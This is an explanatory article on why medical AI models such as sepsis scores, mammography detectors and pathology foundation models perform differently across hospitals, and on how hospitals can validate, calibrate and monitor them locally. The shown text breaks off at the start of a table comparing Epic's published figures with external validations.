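# Deploying Medical AI Safely Across Different Hospitals: Local Testing, Monitoring and Correction

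## Medical AI models, hospitals and how accuracy is measured

A medical AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from the scans or records of past patients and applies them to new ones. Hospitals use such models to mark suspicious areas on X-rays, estimate who is about to become seriously ill and write up visits. A model that works well in one hospital can work badly in another. The Epic Sepsis Model version 2, made by the records-software company Epic Systems, scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated the cut-off score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four US health systems. The cut-off ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta,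 although all four had tuned the model to their own past patients before using it. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's cut-off, and Emory would have had more false alarms if it had used Michigan's.

### The tools and the people around them

Medical AI tools fall roughly into three kinds, grouped by their inputs and outputs. One kind, the image reader, takes in a scan, photograph or pathology slide and marks or names what looks abnormal. For example, DeepHealth's Chest XRay detects suspected abnormalities on a chest X-ray and shows where they are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared it in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

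A risk score uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate how likely that patient is to have or develop a condition. Some risk scores run repeatedly, such as the Epic model, which recalculates every 15 minutes for every patient in the emergency department and on the wards. Others run once, before a particular decision.

A language-model tool uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to read or write clinical text. It might turn a recorded conversation into a visit note, or a long patient record into a one-page summary. Some tools are starting to both read images and write text. Aidoc's First Read analyzes a chest X-ray and then drafts the text of the radiology report, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The FDA's breakthrough designation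 brings priority review but is not itself permission to sell the tool.

The maker of a medical AI model builds and supplies it, and the regulator decides whether the maker may market it. The hospital chooses whether to install it, connects it to local scanners and records, and decides who receives the output. A clinician then decides what to do about a particular patient. The regulator's role is limited. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. US law also excludes administrative software, electronic patient records and some decision-support software from the FDA's authority, so a hospital can be using AI that the FDA has never examined. Decision-support software is excluded only if it meets certain conditions, one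 of which is that a professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The FDA's public list is the closest thing to a census of the AI tools it authorizes. The September 4, 2026 update has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to June 29, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,230 entries in radiology and 154 in cardiovascular medicine. All but 61 came through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally without a new clinical trial. The FDA cautions on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. The list also does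 not show how many hospitals use each product.

Almost none of the authorized devices use language models. Mesko puts the number at zero, which is slightly too low because the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription tool for managing insulin, on December 23, 2025. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traced the clearance in the FDA's database. UpDoc's maker announced the clearance only in June 2026 and described the tool as the first cleared software device with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

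### Right alerts and wrong ones

A model might give each of 1,000 patients a risk score for a disease that 100 of them have. Each patient also has a label, which records whether the disease is present or absent. The model raises an alert when a patient's score passes a set value, called the threshold.

Suppose the model flags 80 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, is 810 out of 900, or 90%. A nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, gives this probability. Here, 80 of the 170 flagged patients are ill, so the PPV is 47%.

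Now move the model to a hospital where only 2% of patients have the disease, and keep sensitivity and specificity exactly as they were.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 47% | 14% |

At the second hospital six alerts in seven are false. The model treats each ill patient and each healthy patient just as it did before, but there are fewer ill patients to find and more healthy ones to flag by mistake. With prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) written as p, the general formula is

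PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

A PPV from another hospital therefore means little to a buyer who does not know how common the disease was there.

Lowering the threshold lets the model catch more of the ill patients, but it also flags more of the healthy ones. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a needless intervention. Their example is ADNEX, a risk score that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumor is to be malignant. A surgeon who operates more extensively whenever the risk is 10% or higher accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. In general, a threshold of t means accepting (1 − t)/t false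 positives for each true positive. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced ADNEX thresholds from 5% (19 false positives for each true positive) to 40% (three for every two). Two hospitals could therefore have good reasons to run the same model at different thresholds.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), unlike sensitivity, specificity and PPV, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a test on 894 women.

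The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by imagining every ADNEX probability divided by 100. The order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below any sensible threshold. They also argue that no AUROC value shows a model is useful, because the measure doesn't account for the consequences of each kind of error.

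The division by 100 would ruin calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the event happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk will have the condition. A model can be calibrated on average and still be useless for telling patients apart. In the first hospital above, a program that gave everyone a 10% risk would be right about the total number of cases but have an AUROC of 0.5.

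Poor calibration causes harm when doctors use a risk threshold to decide what to do. Suppose they offer a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, they will perform many unnecessary biopsies, no matter how well it ranks the men by risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and finds that calibration usually suffers more than ranking when a model moves to a new setting. It cites a model for death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Based on the spread of results, the AUROC in a new group could be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87, and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths between 0.23 and 1.89. The model could therefore predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half of them.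 A buyer cannot tell from the AUROC alone whether the model will overestimate or underestimate deaths.

### Three forms of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. X stands for everything the model receives about a patient, and Y for whether the patient has the condition or goes on to have the outcome in question. P(X) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, P(Y) is how common the condition is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the condition given the inputs, which a risk score is meant to estimate. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for measuring these differences, describes three forms of dataset shift.

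In covariate shift, the inputs P(X) change while P(Y|X) stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe an ovarian-tumor study in which the average age of patients at the nine largest centers ranged from 43 to 56. This difference is pure covariate shift if two women with the same age and scan findings have the same risk wherever they are treated. Covariate shift can still worsen a model's performance, because the new hospital may see many patients of a type that was rare in the training data, and because patients who are more alike are harder for any model to rank by risk.

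Label shift, or prior shift, is a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) held fixed. Ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, but their proportions differ. In the same ovarian study, 26% of patients at specialist oncology centers had a malignant tumor, against 10% elsewhere. The table above shows pure label shift. Sensitivity depends only on the model's results for ill patients, and specificity only on its results for healthy ones, so the PPV changes between hospitals while sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

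The predicted risks also become inaccurate. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X), so a change in how common the disease is changes the correct risk for every patient, even though the disease looks the same. Between the two hospitals in the table, the odds that a random patient is ill fall from 10:90 to 2:98, a factor of about 0.18. Every patient's odds must be multiplied by this factor, so a correctly predicted risk of 50% at the first hospital becomes about 16% at the second. Label shift is therefore comparatively easy to correct once the hospital knows its own disease rate, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends corrections of this kind.

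Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between a patient's data X and the outcome or diagnosis Y, that a new disease rate does not explain. Two patients with identical records can face different risks because of where they are treated. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives differing standards of care as one cause. For example, if a hospital has unusually good aftercare, fewer of its surgical patients may die than a model predicts, even though their records look like those of patients elsewhere. Different diagnostic criteria can also lead two hospitals to label the same record differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* ranks concept shift as the most severe form of shift because the rule the model learned no longer holds.

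Hospitals seldom differ in only one of these ways. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that P(X) and P(Y|X) can change together, and that a repair designed for either one alone will then fail. Some differences also don't fit neatly into these categories. For example, a tumor may look different on another manufacturer's scanner, which changes P(X|Y), but label shift assumes that P(X|Y) stays fixed. Under any of these shifts, the model keeps producing scores as before, without any warning. Fernández-Narro and colleagues call this a "silent failure".

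### Internal, external and local validation

Validation means measuring a model's accuracy on patients whose data was not used to build it. In internal validation, those patients come from the same population as the training data. The maker typically sets aside a random portion of its records and tests the model on them. The result shows whether the model merely memorized its training cases, but gives almost no information about its accuracy at other hospitals.

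External validation means testing a model on patients from elsewhere, though Van Calster and colleagues also count a test on later patients at the original hospital. For a hospital buying a model, the narrower sense is the useful one, a test on patients from a site that supplied no training data. A site is one hospital, or one group of hospitals that share equipment, records and practices. Good external results are encouraging, but even dozens of them would not guarantee that the model works at the next site, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend validating a model locally before a hospital puts it into use.

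Local validation tests a model on patients at the site where it will run. It need not be external validation in the narrow sense. For example, the four health systems in the sepsis study each supplied past records for tuning the model, and the study then measured its accuracy on their later patients.

A hospital that wants to install a model starts with the maker's evidence, because reading it takes little effort and may rule the product out. It then tests the model on its own past patients or, for a language-model tool, on its own clinical text. Next it checks the live data feed and does a silent run, in which the model scores current patients but clinicians do not see the output, so a bad model has still harmed nobody. Once clinicians do see the output, the hospital has to find out whether patients are better off, which it cannot tell from accuracy figures. From then on it monitors for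 drift, meaning dataset shift that develops over time at one site, and allows for the fact that clinicians who act on an alert may prevent the event the model predicted. If accuracy falls, the hospital can switch the model off, have it retrained, or have it recalibrated, which means adjusting its predicted risks to local event rates.

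## Why the same model performs differently in different hospitals

Hospitals differ in their imaging machines, in how ill their patients are, and in how staff order tests and keep records. Any of these differences can cause dataset shift. Before installing a model, a hospital needs to know which differences apply, because some cause more serious problems than others. For example, a threshold that doesn't suit the local scanner is much less serious than a model that has learned to recognize the scanner.

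### Scanners, software and stains

A test at the breast screening service in Scotland's Grampian region shows how much equipment can matter. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial cancer detector made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on mammograms (breast X-rays) from 55,916 past screening visits. Mia scores each visit from 0 to 1, and a score at or above the threshold means the woman should be recalled for more tests. Kheiron had trained Mia partly on images from Hologic machines, the make that Grampian uses, but nobody had evaluated it on Grampian's particular Hologic model. At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the service had recalled.

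Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, so Kheiron calculated a new threshold from a sample of local images. The researchers then noticed jumps in the recall rate at four of the machines. Each jump coincided with an upgrade to the mammography machine's software, while Mia stayed the same. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new, while the first human reader's rate barely changed. Using separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.27 and 0.43, brought Mia's recall rate down to 13.0%. With these thresholds, Mia flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first human reader flagged 86.1% and recalled only 5.4% of women.

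The change in the images was hardly visible to the human eye, according to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026). The audit covered the settings of 498 mammography machines across the UK and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its software. Siemens machines used X-ray doses from 80% to 150% of the standard. Five screening units had Fujifilm machines, and no two of those units processed their images in the same way. The audit didn't involve running any AI on these machines, so it doesn't show how many of the differences would matter.

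How well radiologists read poor-quality images may not predict how well a model will. Verboom and colleagues simulated faults such as noise and poor contrast on 80 mammograms, and the faults affected the performance of two commercial AI systems more than that of 13 expert radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists*.

Some models perform much more consistently across hospitals than Mia did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography model on past images from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. The model performed well at all five, and performed similarly on Hologic, Siemens and GE machines. But it recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer type of Hologic machine and 6.3% of those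 whose images came from an older type. A hospital that checked only which manufacturers the model supports would have missed this difference.

In pathology, slides vary between hospitals because laboratories use different dyes and procedures to stain thin slices of tissue. Scanners then add more variation. Many pathology tools are now built on a foundation model, a large network that turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train a smaller model on the embeddings to recognize, say, a type of cancer. If the embeddings also encode which hospital the slide came from, every tool built on them receives that information.

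They do record it. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five medical centers and ran them through ten foundation models. From the embeddings of one of these models, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the medical center with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with only 83%. They also looked at the 50 most similar embeddings to each patch and calculated

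robustness index = (neighbors with the same cancer type) / (neighbors from the same center).

A value below 1 means patches resemble others from the same center more than others of the same cancer type. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

A model could encode which hospital an image came from without that information affecting predictions. To test this, de Jong and colleagues examined image patches that a nearest-neighbor classifier had misclassified and identified the neighbors that led to each error. If the hospital had no influence, a fifth of those neighbors would have come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the same hospital.

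Later researchers have reduced the problem but not removed it. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that a model's output for the same piece of tissue can vary with the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes extra training that taught seven foundation models to give similar embeddings to matching tissue patches across 50 combinations of stain and scanner. On a version of the robustness index that runs from 0 to 1, Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.84 and the other six models reached about 0.9, but calibration got worse for several models. The benchmark behind these scores, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) also uses, covers 34 medical centers, but *HERO* (2026) notes that current tests of this kind use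 small patches. Nobody has yet shown the same gains for whole slides and real prognoses across institutions.

### Models that recognize the hospital

Image features that reveal which hospital took an X-ray do the most damage when they also predict the diagnosis. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

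A neural network correctly identified the source of 99.98% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 99.95% of those from NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have done much to hide the source, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading, because the AUROC within each hospital was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

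Combining the hospitals' data made it easier to rank the pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, that the AUROC is based on. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. So in roughly 73% of pairs, a program could pick the patient with pneumonia just by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this with a trivial program that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

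These figures alone don't prove that the detector used the shortcut, since Indiana's patients differed in other ways. An experiment gives stronger evidence. Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the two training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
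|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the detector did on X-rays from the training hospitals. In Indiana, it did worse whenever pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals than when they were equal. With equal rates, it did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Detectors trained at a single hospital also showed no clear loss in Indiana, although each did worse at the other large hospital.

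A model trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish the two departments' X-rays every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so the scanner helped predict the diagnosis. The emergency department's images also had inverted colors, which Zech and colleagues discovered only when they looked through the images by hand.

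Later work has found other shortcuts and partial remedies. *RoentMod* (2025) addresses models that infer one chest condition from the presence of another. Its software adds a single finding to a real X-ray, so that conditions appear together less predictably in the training data. Training on these altered images largely removed the shortcut and generally improved accuracy, but the new model tended to miss a second condition when one was already present. Pathology has a particularly clear example of the original problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes that in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tumor slides, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognizes the site can therefore identify the cancer type from it.

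### Hospitals with sicker patients

A model can use only genuine signs of disease and still do worse at a hospital where those signs are less distinctive. For example, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), a research letter in JAMA Internal Medicine, reported this after comparing the model's accuracy at nine US hospitals in one network. The study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

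Results were worse where sepsis was more common, even though a higher rate of disease raises the PPV when nothing else changes. Here the patients without sepsis differed too. The onset of sepsis stands out in someone recovering from a routine operation, who usually has fairly normal vital signs and blood tests, but someone with advanced cancer may have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without sepsis. According to the letter, sepsis may be harder to distinguish in sicker patients, and such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. This is plausible, but nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of sepsis rates, other illnesses and cancer, which tend to occur together.

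The mix also varies between departments of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared patients with and without sepsis and found that 95.1% of the variables differed to a statistically significant degree in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. White cell counts and creatinine, both routinely used to identify sepsis, did not differ significantly between the two groups in some departments. Lactate was the only variable that differed significantly in all nine. Significance depends partly on the number of patients, so these percentages are a rough guide. Machine-learning models performed more consistently across departments than simple scores with fixed rules.

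### Local habits in the record

A risk score depends on what staff choose to measure and record. The same blood test result means different things depending on whether a doctor ordered the test out of concern or because the ward orders it for everyone. The time of a test can also be informative. For example, if a laboratory runs only urgent samples at weekends, a weekend result suggests a sicker patient.

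Researchers have known about this problem since they first built such models. In 1961 Homer Warner produced the first probabilistic model linking symptoms to disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. About twenty years later Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnosis program built with one site's data could work at others, because surveys showed that the frequency and presentation of diseases varied so much from place to place.

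The modern version of the argument is that failure at a new hospital is what one should expect, even from a carefully built model. Let C stand for the causes of a disease, E for its effects in the body, Y for the outcome to predict and T for the hospital. If a model knew C and E exactly, the hospital would make no difference:

P(Y | C, E, T) = P(Y | C, E).

But nobody observes the death of heart muscle directly. Staff record observations O, such as an enzyme level or a billing code, and the hospital's habits influence which observations they make, when, and with what instruments. In general, then,

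P(Y | O, T) ≠ P(Y | O).

A model trained to predict an outcome from one hospital's records learns a mixture of how the disease behaves and how that hospital records it. A more powerful model will learn more of both. On this view, a model that uses local patterns is using real information, not cheating. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and a model can infer the same thing from the data. But that information is specific to one hospital. Removing everything local would leave little to predict with, because local practice affects nearly every variable in a record.

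A model for eye disease made errors in 5.5% of referral decisions on scans from a familiar type of scanner and 46% on scans from another type. One part of the model mapped the layers of the eye, and a second part diagnosed disease from that map. Retraining only the first part on the new scanner's images cut the error rate to about 3%, which showed that the diagnostic part still worked and the errors had come from the mapping.

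Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used intensive-care records from 179 US hospitals. For each of the ten largest, they trained a simple model to predict death in hospital from 14 facts about a patient's first 24 hours, such as age and temperature, and tested it at the other nine. The patient data differed significantly between every pair of hospitals, as the argument predicts, but the models mostly performed almost as well at the new hospital. The middle half of AUROCs there ran from 0.777 to 0.832. The median fall from the original hospital was only 0.018, and some models improved.

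Even when the median loss is small, some models can lose much more. Models from the hospital with the most patients, which also had an unusually low death rate, lost a median of 0.087 in AUROC. Singh and colleagues also grouped African American, Hispanic and Asian patients together and compared them with everyone else. In the middle half of transfers, the share of deaths the model failed to predict differed between the two groups by 4.6 to 16.8 percentage points. Neither AUROC nor calibration showed these gaps.

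The data therefore differ between hospitals as expected, but simple models of this kind rank patients at new hospitals better than expected. All the hospitals belonged to one remote intensive-care program, and most intensive-care units routinely measure the 14 inputs. A model that uses billing codes, order times and free text can learn far more local habits, so these results are not evidence that it would rank patients as well at a new hospital.

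Some of the apparent variation comes from the labels, because two hospitals that label patients differently can report different accuracy for a model that behaves identically in both. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested one model in one US health system and found that its accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. In the pneumonia study, X-rays for which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility were more likely to be labeled positive at Mount Sinai than at the other two institutions.

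### Why calibration suffers more than ranking

Singh and colleagues found a larger problem with the predicted risks themselves. They measured calibration with the calibration slope, b, which comes from fitting the equation

log-odds of actual death = a + b × (log-odds of predicted death).

A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. At the new hospitals, the middle half of slopes ranged from 0.725 to 0.983. With a slope of 0.725 and a = 0, patients with a predicted 90% risk of death have an actual risk of about 83%, and those with a predicted 2% risk have an actual risk of nearly 6%, almost three times the prediction.

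The change of hospital was only partly responsible for the models' extreme predictions. Singh and colleagues trained each model on no more than 1,631 patient stays, and models trained on small datasets tend to make such predictions even at the hospital where they were trained. The median calibration slope at the new hospitals was 0.853, against an ideal of 1. The median fall in slope from the original hospital was 0.074, about half of that shortfall.

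Calibration is more fragile than ranking because many differences between hospitals shift nearly all patients' risks or scores in the same direction. Better intensive care lowers nearly everyone's risk of dying, and new image processing can raise nearly every score. A change that keeps patients in the same order, such as dividing every ADNEX risk by 100, harms calibration but not the AUROC. A difference harms the ranking only if it affects some patients more than others, as when cancer makes patients without sepsis look septic, or when a shortcut the model relied on stops working.

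Imaging models can rank patients well at a new hospital and still recall too many of them at the preset threshold. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, but its preset threshold would have recalled almost half the women. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's model on current patients at 12 London sites, without letting it affect care, its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on past images. But it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, more than they had intended, so they changed the threshold. The pneumonia detectors were an extreme case, with calibration slopes from 0.047 to 10.4 depending on where Zech and colleagues trained and tested them. A hospital can often fix a uniform error by adjusting the threshold or recalibrating, but if the model ranks patients poorly, the hospital usually needs to retrain or replace it.

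### An inventory to fill in before testing

A hospital can write down most of these differences before it runs the model on any patient. The table lists what to record. The model's maker should supply the same facts about its training and test data so that the hospital can compare the two.

| What to record | Where to find it | What it may explain |
|---|---|---|
| Make, model and software version of every scanner, and the date of its last upgrade | Image file headers, service records | A jump in alerts on one machine |
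| Image processing, X-ray dose and accessories | Image file headers, medical physics staff | Scores that run high or low on one machine |
| Staining procedure and slide scanner, for pathology | The laboratory | Errors that follow the laboratory, not the tissue |
| Which departments each scanner serves, and how common the condition is in each | Scheduling and patient records | A scanner that works as a shortcut |
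| Text, markers or inverted colors on some images only | A look through a sample by hand | Shortcuts that no settings list would reveal |
| Condition rate, age, cancer and other illnesses, by department | Patient records | False alerts and poor ranking |
| Number of patients, and of cases, in each racial or ethnic group | Patient records | Gaps that an average hides |
| The exact definition behind the label | Coding rules, clinical leads | Accuracy that differs only on paper |
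| When staff order each test the model uses, and how often a result is missing | Order records, ward staff | Results that mean something different here |
| Codes and units for each laboratory test | The laboratory system | Inputs that the model misreads |

Image-processing settings can be hard to find and interpret. Mackenzie and colleagues found that each mammography manufacturer stores them in a different part of the image file, often as a string of letters and numbers with no key, and that some entries are missing. A hospital could start with the seven mammography settings that *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined: machine version, tube voltage, two measures of X-ray exposure, paddle size, compression force and breast thickness.

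The inventory is useful for deciding how to break down the results of a local test. In Grampian, a single recall rate for the whole service would have hidden the effect of the software upgrade, which became obvious once the researchers plotted the rate for each machine over time. The inventory can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Singh and colleagues calculated how much the patient data differed between each pair of hospitals, and this difference correlated only weakly with the loss of performance.

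## Reading the evidence the maker supplies

A maker might claim that its model detects sepsis early, with an AUROC of 0.83. A hospital can't check this claim until it knows which patients the model scored, what data the model used, what counted as sepsis, when the score had to appear and how staff were meant to respond. The maker could make the claim testable by specifying that the model will score adults in the emergency department or on a ward every 15 minutes, using vital signs and blood tests. In at least 60% of those who develop sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, the score would pass the alert threshold before anyone orders antibiotics. A nurse would go to the bedside after each alert, and at least one alert in five would be correct.

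Details about which patients are included and how cases are labelled can matter a lot. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The label needs to be defined just as precisely. For Sepsis-3, Wong and colleagues required a rise of at least two points on a standard organ-failure scale between 48 hours before and 24 hours after a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics at around the same time.

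### Which documents to ask for

If the FDA has authorized a device, the hospital can start with the public summary of the evidence behind the decision. It should also ask the maker for a model card, a short standardized description of how the maker trained and tested the model and where its use is appropriate. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* recommends supplementing the model card with an evaluation report, an implementation guide and a data card describing the dataset. A hospital can ask for more than the law requires the maker to disclose before it signs a contract.

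The most useful additional evidence is a breakdown of results by site and by scanner. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers 20 products approved in Japan, including a lung-nodule detector whose maker reported results for four scanner brands. Sensitivity was similar on all four, between 65% and 69%, but the detector made 2.9 false marks per patient on Siemens scanners and 1.3 on Canon scanners. The patients scanned on each brand may also have differed, and the maker gave no separate results for the five US institutions that supplied images.

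The description of the test set should include how many patients had the condition, because makers often test on a much higher proportion of patients with the condition than a hospital would see. Another product in the Japanese review had a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 90.7% for COVID-19 on 190 cases, 83 of them positive. In that test set, about 86% of flagged patients had COVID-19. If only 5% of a hospital's patients had it, that figure (the PPV) would fall to about 30%.

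A buyer should also ask whether the images of ill and healthy patients came from the same machines. Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip-fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.78 in internal validation. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

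### What the public summaries leave out

Most FDA summaries don't contain enough information to fill in the testable statement above. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Of these summaries, 53.3% omitted the sample size and 81.6% omitted the number of test sites. Where reported, the medians were 300 patients and four sites. Only 24.0% of summaries included the sensitivity, 6.2% the PPV and 4.5% the demographic make-up of the test patients.

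Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices authorized up to August 2024. The makers reported a clinical performance study for 55.9% of the devices and stated that they had done none for another 24.1%. Half of the reported studies had no description of their design, and fewer than a third had results by sex.

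Newer summaries are somewhat better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29.2% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorized in 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% gave the race or ethnicity of test patients, up from 3.6% earlier.

These percentages overstate the problem a little, because the FDA's list includes scanners and measuring software for which sensitivity may not be meaningful. The maker may also have done a test that the public summary leaves out, so the hospital has to ask.

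Evidence that patients end up healthier is much rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the devices authorized by December 5, 2025 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They found the registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed trials that the summaries don't mention. They also found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 devices. Lin and colleagues, however, searched the medical literature by device and company name and found publications for 272 devices from a smaller set, most with just one or two papers.

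### Epic's figures and other people's

Epic's prediction tools show how far a maker's figures can be from results elsewhere. Epic publishes its figures in model briefs, which only institutions with access to its customer website can read. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared these figures with the published external validations from January 2018 to August 2025. The review found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and pooled the results for the five tools with more than one study.

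| Epic tool | Studies | Patients or visits | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
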